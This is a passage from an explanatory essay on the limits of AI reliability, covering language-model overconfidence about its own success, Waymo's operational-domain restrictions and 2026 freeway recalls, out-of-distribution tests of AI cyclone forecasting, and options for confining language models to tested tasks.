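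Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding tasks in a row, which it could accept or decline, with $1 for each success and a $1 penalty for each failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. Accepting every task or declining every task would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. All of them continued to predict success more than half the time, even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they gained experience, mainly because they became more cautious and accepted fewer offers, not because they got better at telling which ones they would fail at.

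### Confidence on tasks that people cannot mark

People need answers marked right or wrong to measure calibration, correct an overconfident system or set a conformal threshold. Suppose a system states 90% confidence in each of 500 sums and 500 research plans, but only the sums have been marked, and 90% of them are right. The share of good plans could be 50% or 99%, and the results for the sums don't show which. Reweighting the marked answers cannot help if none of them is a research plan.

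Training on human marks could also teach a system the wrong kind of confidence. Kadavath and colleagues define a correct answer as one that is true "according to humans". This makes little difference on trivia, but where examiners make mistakes, training on their marks would reward high confidence in a persuasive error and low confidence in a right answer that the examiners reject.

Evidence from tasks that people can mark also suggests caution. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, confidence became less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task. The models in *Blind Spots* predicted less success on a harder benchmark, but their actual success rates fell further, so their overconfidence grew by two to three percentage points. That increase is small, but both benchmarks contained the same general kind of work.

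Open problems in mathematics allow a more direct test, because a proof can settle a question that nobody could answer when the system made its forecast. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 conjectures and estimated its chance of solving each. The researchers cut the list to 87, partly because some conjectures had already been resolved. They found the estimates useful for ranking the conjectures but "badly wrong as literal success probabilities".

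A mathematician could therefore use the estimates to decide which conjecture to give the model first, but not to predict how many it would solve. The model kept only conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, so the experiment does not show whether it can recognise the problems it is likely to fail. Research plans cannot be verified with a proof, so people may be unable to check even how the model ranks them.

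## Restricting use to conditions that have been tested

People can limit a system to certain conditions even when they cannot predict where it will fail. Engineers who build self-driving cars have no list of every situation in which a car would crash, so they write down the conditions in which it may drive, called its operational domain. They test the car in those conditions and keep it out of all others.

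### The four steps

Standards for automated driving cover four steps:

1. Describe the domain. J3016, the standard from the engineering association SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation, lets a description include places, weather, time of day and features of the road and traffic. ISO 34503 offers a vocabulary for writing one. A taxi company might specify mapped streets in Phoenix with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, without flooding.
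2. Validate the system inside the domain. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't cope with a situation. Developers test the hazardous situations they know about and look for unknown ones on roads and in simulation.
3. Detect departures. A car that comes to a flooded street has to recognise that it is about to leave its domain.
4. Fall back safely. Under J3016, a car without a driver must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", which means stopping in a way that reduces the risk of a crash.

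Restricting use to tested conditions requires much less knowledge than finding every way a system can fail. If a car never drives in snow, nobody needs to know how badly it would drive there. But a mistake in any of the four steps can put the car in a situation it can't handle, and a good average record may not reveal the mistake.

### Waymo's record on city streets

The driverless taxi company Waymo has published the most detailed record. It compared 271.3 million miles of its cars' driving, up to June 2026, with police crash data from the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo did this analysis itself, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles in which the cars also did much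 better than human drivers.

These figures apply only to certain conditions. The human crash rates exclude freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a comparison, and none of the cities gets much snow. The 82% is good evidence that the cars are safer than people on the streets where they mostly drive, but it doesn't show whether they are safer on freeways.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

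Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The table lists the main incidents of 2026 that led to restrictions. The April and May entries come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The later entries come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

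| Date | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases, drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the handling of closures |
| 20 April | In one case, detected possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on | Excluded more places and weather conditions the same day |
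| 18 May | In seven cases, drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Had eleven more incidents in closed lanes | Stopped all freeway rides after California intervened |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department was concerned about workers in construction zones and also cited a car that had apparently tried to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. After the ban, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

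On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and for now Waymo's only remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo says the autumn incidents in closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed.

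The fourth step failed at the flooded road, where the car detected the danger but did not stop. Waymo responded by narrowing what its report calls the "approved scope of operation", using weather controls and changes to its maps. It could do this within a day because it did not have to teach the car anything new.

Construction zones are harder to exclude. A domain that includes a freeway also includes that freeway with a lane closed, unless somebody has marked the closure on the map or the car recognises it. Waymo can mark planned closures, and its June remedy included better ways of identifying them. But workers can move cones, and police can stop traffic anywhere. Recognising the closure may not be enough. According to Waymo's report on the May incidents, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

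The June software was meant to correct both faults and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone, but the autumn incidents show that it did not do so reliably. Fixing the known cases left the system vulnerable to others, as with the repairs to KataGo.

A car can have this weakness and still be much safer than people on average. Suppose one in every 10,000 miles it drives is in a closed lane, and it has one injury crash per 1,000 of those miles. Its injury crash rate in closed lanes would be about 265 times the human rate on ordinary streets. Yet its overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, still 80% below the human rate. Waymo's actual incidents affected its record even less, because entering a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash.

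Unexpected failures have also occurred on city streets. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing, though nearly every human driver knows to wait.

### A boundary in physical quantities

Weather forecasters can describe a domain more precisely because they measure quantities such as pressure and wind speed. AI weather models learn from decades of these measurements, so researchers can remove the most extreme weather from the training data and then test how well a model forecasts it.

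In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the AI weather model FourCastNet on tropical cyclones stronger than those in its training data. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so they removed every snapshot from the 1979–2015 training data in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of categories 3 to 5. They then tested the model on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 that reached about Category 5, the highest, with pressures below 970 hPa.

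For comparison, they trained versions on other selections of the data, repeating each training five times from different random starting values:

| Data removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| All strong cyclones | Strengthening almost stopped near the limit of the training data |
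| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Some skill in the Western Pacific, and as good as the full version for 3 of 13 cyclones |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

The version trained without a random quarter of the data did as well as the version trained on all of it, so the model needed examples of strong cyclones rather than more data.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours. Nearly all the forecasts from the full version of the model reached Category 5 pressures, but about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then strengthened only slowly, to a moderate Category 3 storm. Nothing in the output indicated that these forecasts were wrong.

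Ordinary tests would not have exposed the weakness, because the restricted version was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the Category 5 cyclones. Checking the forecasts against physics would not have helped much either. In a real cyclone, wind and pressure are roughly in balance some distance above the surface. Near the centre, the full version violated this balance about as badly as the restricted one, although it forecast strength far better.

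In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's AI model predicted storm paths more accurately than other leading models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent AI models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two operational models outperformed a leading physics-based system by more near cyclones than they did globally.

These results are compatible with Sun and colleagues' experiment. Models in use have learned from past Category 5 storms, so most new storms fall within the range they were trained on. The experiment is a warning about a storm stronger than any in the records. DeepMind's lead in predicting paths is little evidence of how well its model would handle such a storm, because paths depend mainly on large-scale winds, which are not unusual even when the storm is.

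*Beyond the record* (2026) objects that such tests can be unfair to AI. If researchers select only extreme cases, even a good forecast of the average outcome will look too low, so they should check what probability the model gave to the extreme. This objection is weaker against Sun and colleagues, because they ran each forecast from 51 slightly different starting points and none of the restricted version's forecasts reached the lowest pressures that occurred. Models trained to give probabilities may still do better than FourCastNet, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it took little compute to train.

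The experiment also shows how easily people can draw the boundary in the wrong place, even with exact measurements. The restricted training data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, so a domain defined by pressure alone would have included Category 5 cyclones. But storms outside the tropics get their energy in a different way, and learning from them did not help with Category 5 cyclones. Defining the domain by ocean would have been too strict, since the model could partly apply what it learned in one ocean to another. Meteorologists could explain both results afterwards because they understand what drives each kind of storm.

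Once people know the right boundary, they can plan a fallback for cases near it. A forecasting centre could switch to a physics-based model when an AI forecast approaches the lowest tropical pressure in the training data. It should check the forecast as well as the current weather, because a storm can start within the range of the training data and leave it a day later. The restricted version's forecasts tended to approach this limit, so the rule would probably have caught many of its failures. It would also have switched models unnecessarily for storms that actually stopped strengthening there.

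### Approved tasks for a language model

A general-purpose language model has no equivalent of the 988 hPa limit. People can measure a prompt's length or identify its language, but these are poor guides to whether the model can answer it. People usually describe a domain by the task and its setting. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to a system's "intended purpose", which includes the context and conditions of use that its provider specifies.

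An organisation can limit staff to a list of tasks it has tested the model on. A law firm might test a model on a sample of its own leases, then let staff use it to summarise leases but not to draft wills. Such a list is easy to understand, and the test resembles real use. But the firm also has to detect requests for tasks that are not on the list, probably with another model, which will make mistakes of its own.

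Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are outside the list. If the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, it lets through ten unapproved requests and blocks 490 legitimate ones. A more lenient detector would block fewer legitimate requests but let more unapproved ones through.

The larger drawback is the work that the firm gives up. People would most like to use a system above human level on problems that nobody has solved, but these are the hardest to test in advance, so a strict list of tested conditions would exclude them.

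### Checking every answer

Another approach is to allow any task as long as somebody checks each answer before acting on it. The range of permitted uses then depends more on what people can check than on what the model can do. The clearest example is machine-checked proof.

When people do the checking, the cost of checking depends mainly on how long it takes. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to write a contract and 20 minutes to check one written by a model. If the lawyer rejects 5% of the drafts and writes those contracts from scratch, the average time per contract is 20 + 0.05 × 120 = 26 minutes. If a proper check takes 100 minutes because the lawyer has to repeat the research, the average is 106 minutes, and the model saves only 14 minutes per contract.

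This creates pressure to check less carefully. People may also approve a wrong answer that looks convincing, as many of the Boston Consulting Group consultants did with GPT-4. The check provides no protection when no person can judge the answer, and an organisation that applied the rule honestly would have to reject all such answers.

### Staged release

Developers can also widen the domain gradually and use each stage to test the system for the next. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, smallest first, while it watched for misuse. Waymo added freeways in some of its cities and withdrew from them when problems appeared. Real use exposes the system to situations that developers did not think to test, though the people in the first stages bear more of the risk.

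A first stage with no reported failures is reassuring only if people notice failures and report them. By the rule of three, a million uses without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about three in a million. But if people report only 5% of failures, a million uses without a report are equivalent to just 50,000 without a failure, and the limit rises to about 60 in a million. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, which helps with failures that somebody has recognised.

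This method suits cars well because their failures are often easy to see. Anyone can tell that a taxi has driven into a construction zone. With a system above human level, users may recognise only a very small proportion of failures, and nobody can measure that proportion without another way of finding the rest.

Staged release also takes time. A developer that waits for enough evidence at each stage will fall behind competitors that do not.

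### When the description misses what matters

All of these methods depend on a description people wrote, and the system may depend on features the description leaves out. The skin lesion classifier in an earlier section relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler. A hospital that approved it for "photographs of skin lesions taken by doctors" would have had no reason to mention rulers. Similarly, two questions about leases may look equivalent to a lawyer even though the model can answer only one of them.

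Testers can establish that failures are rare enough on average across a domain without knowing what causes them, so the domain does not have to follow the exact boundary between success and failure. Some users may still do far worse than the average. Suppose a skin cancer classifier misses every malignant lesion photographed without a ruler, and only 1% of the malignant lesions in the test lacked one. It would miss about 1% of cancers in the test and all of them at a clinic that never uses rulers, although the clinic is inside the approved domain.

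Researchers can also try to discover which features matter and rewrite the description. They could remove the rulers from some photographs and see whether the diagnoses change. This takes little work, but somebody has to suspect the rulers first. Withholding part of the training data, as Sun and colleagues did, also tests only the features that researchers choose, and it takes much more computation. Each of their 25 models took about a week to train on four graphics processors, or about 700 processor-days for all 25. Training a leading language model from scratch even a few times for this purpose would be far more expensive.

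The most practical reply is that people can correct the description after a failure, as Waymo did within a day of the flooded-road incident. This is reasonable when the first few failures do limited harm and people recognise them. But if a medical model recommends the wrong treatment for a rare condition and no doctor notices, the condition will stay on the list of approved uses.
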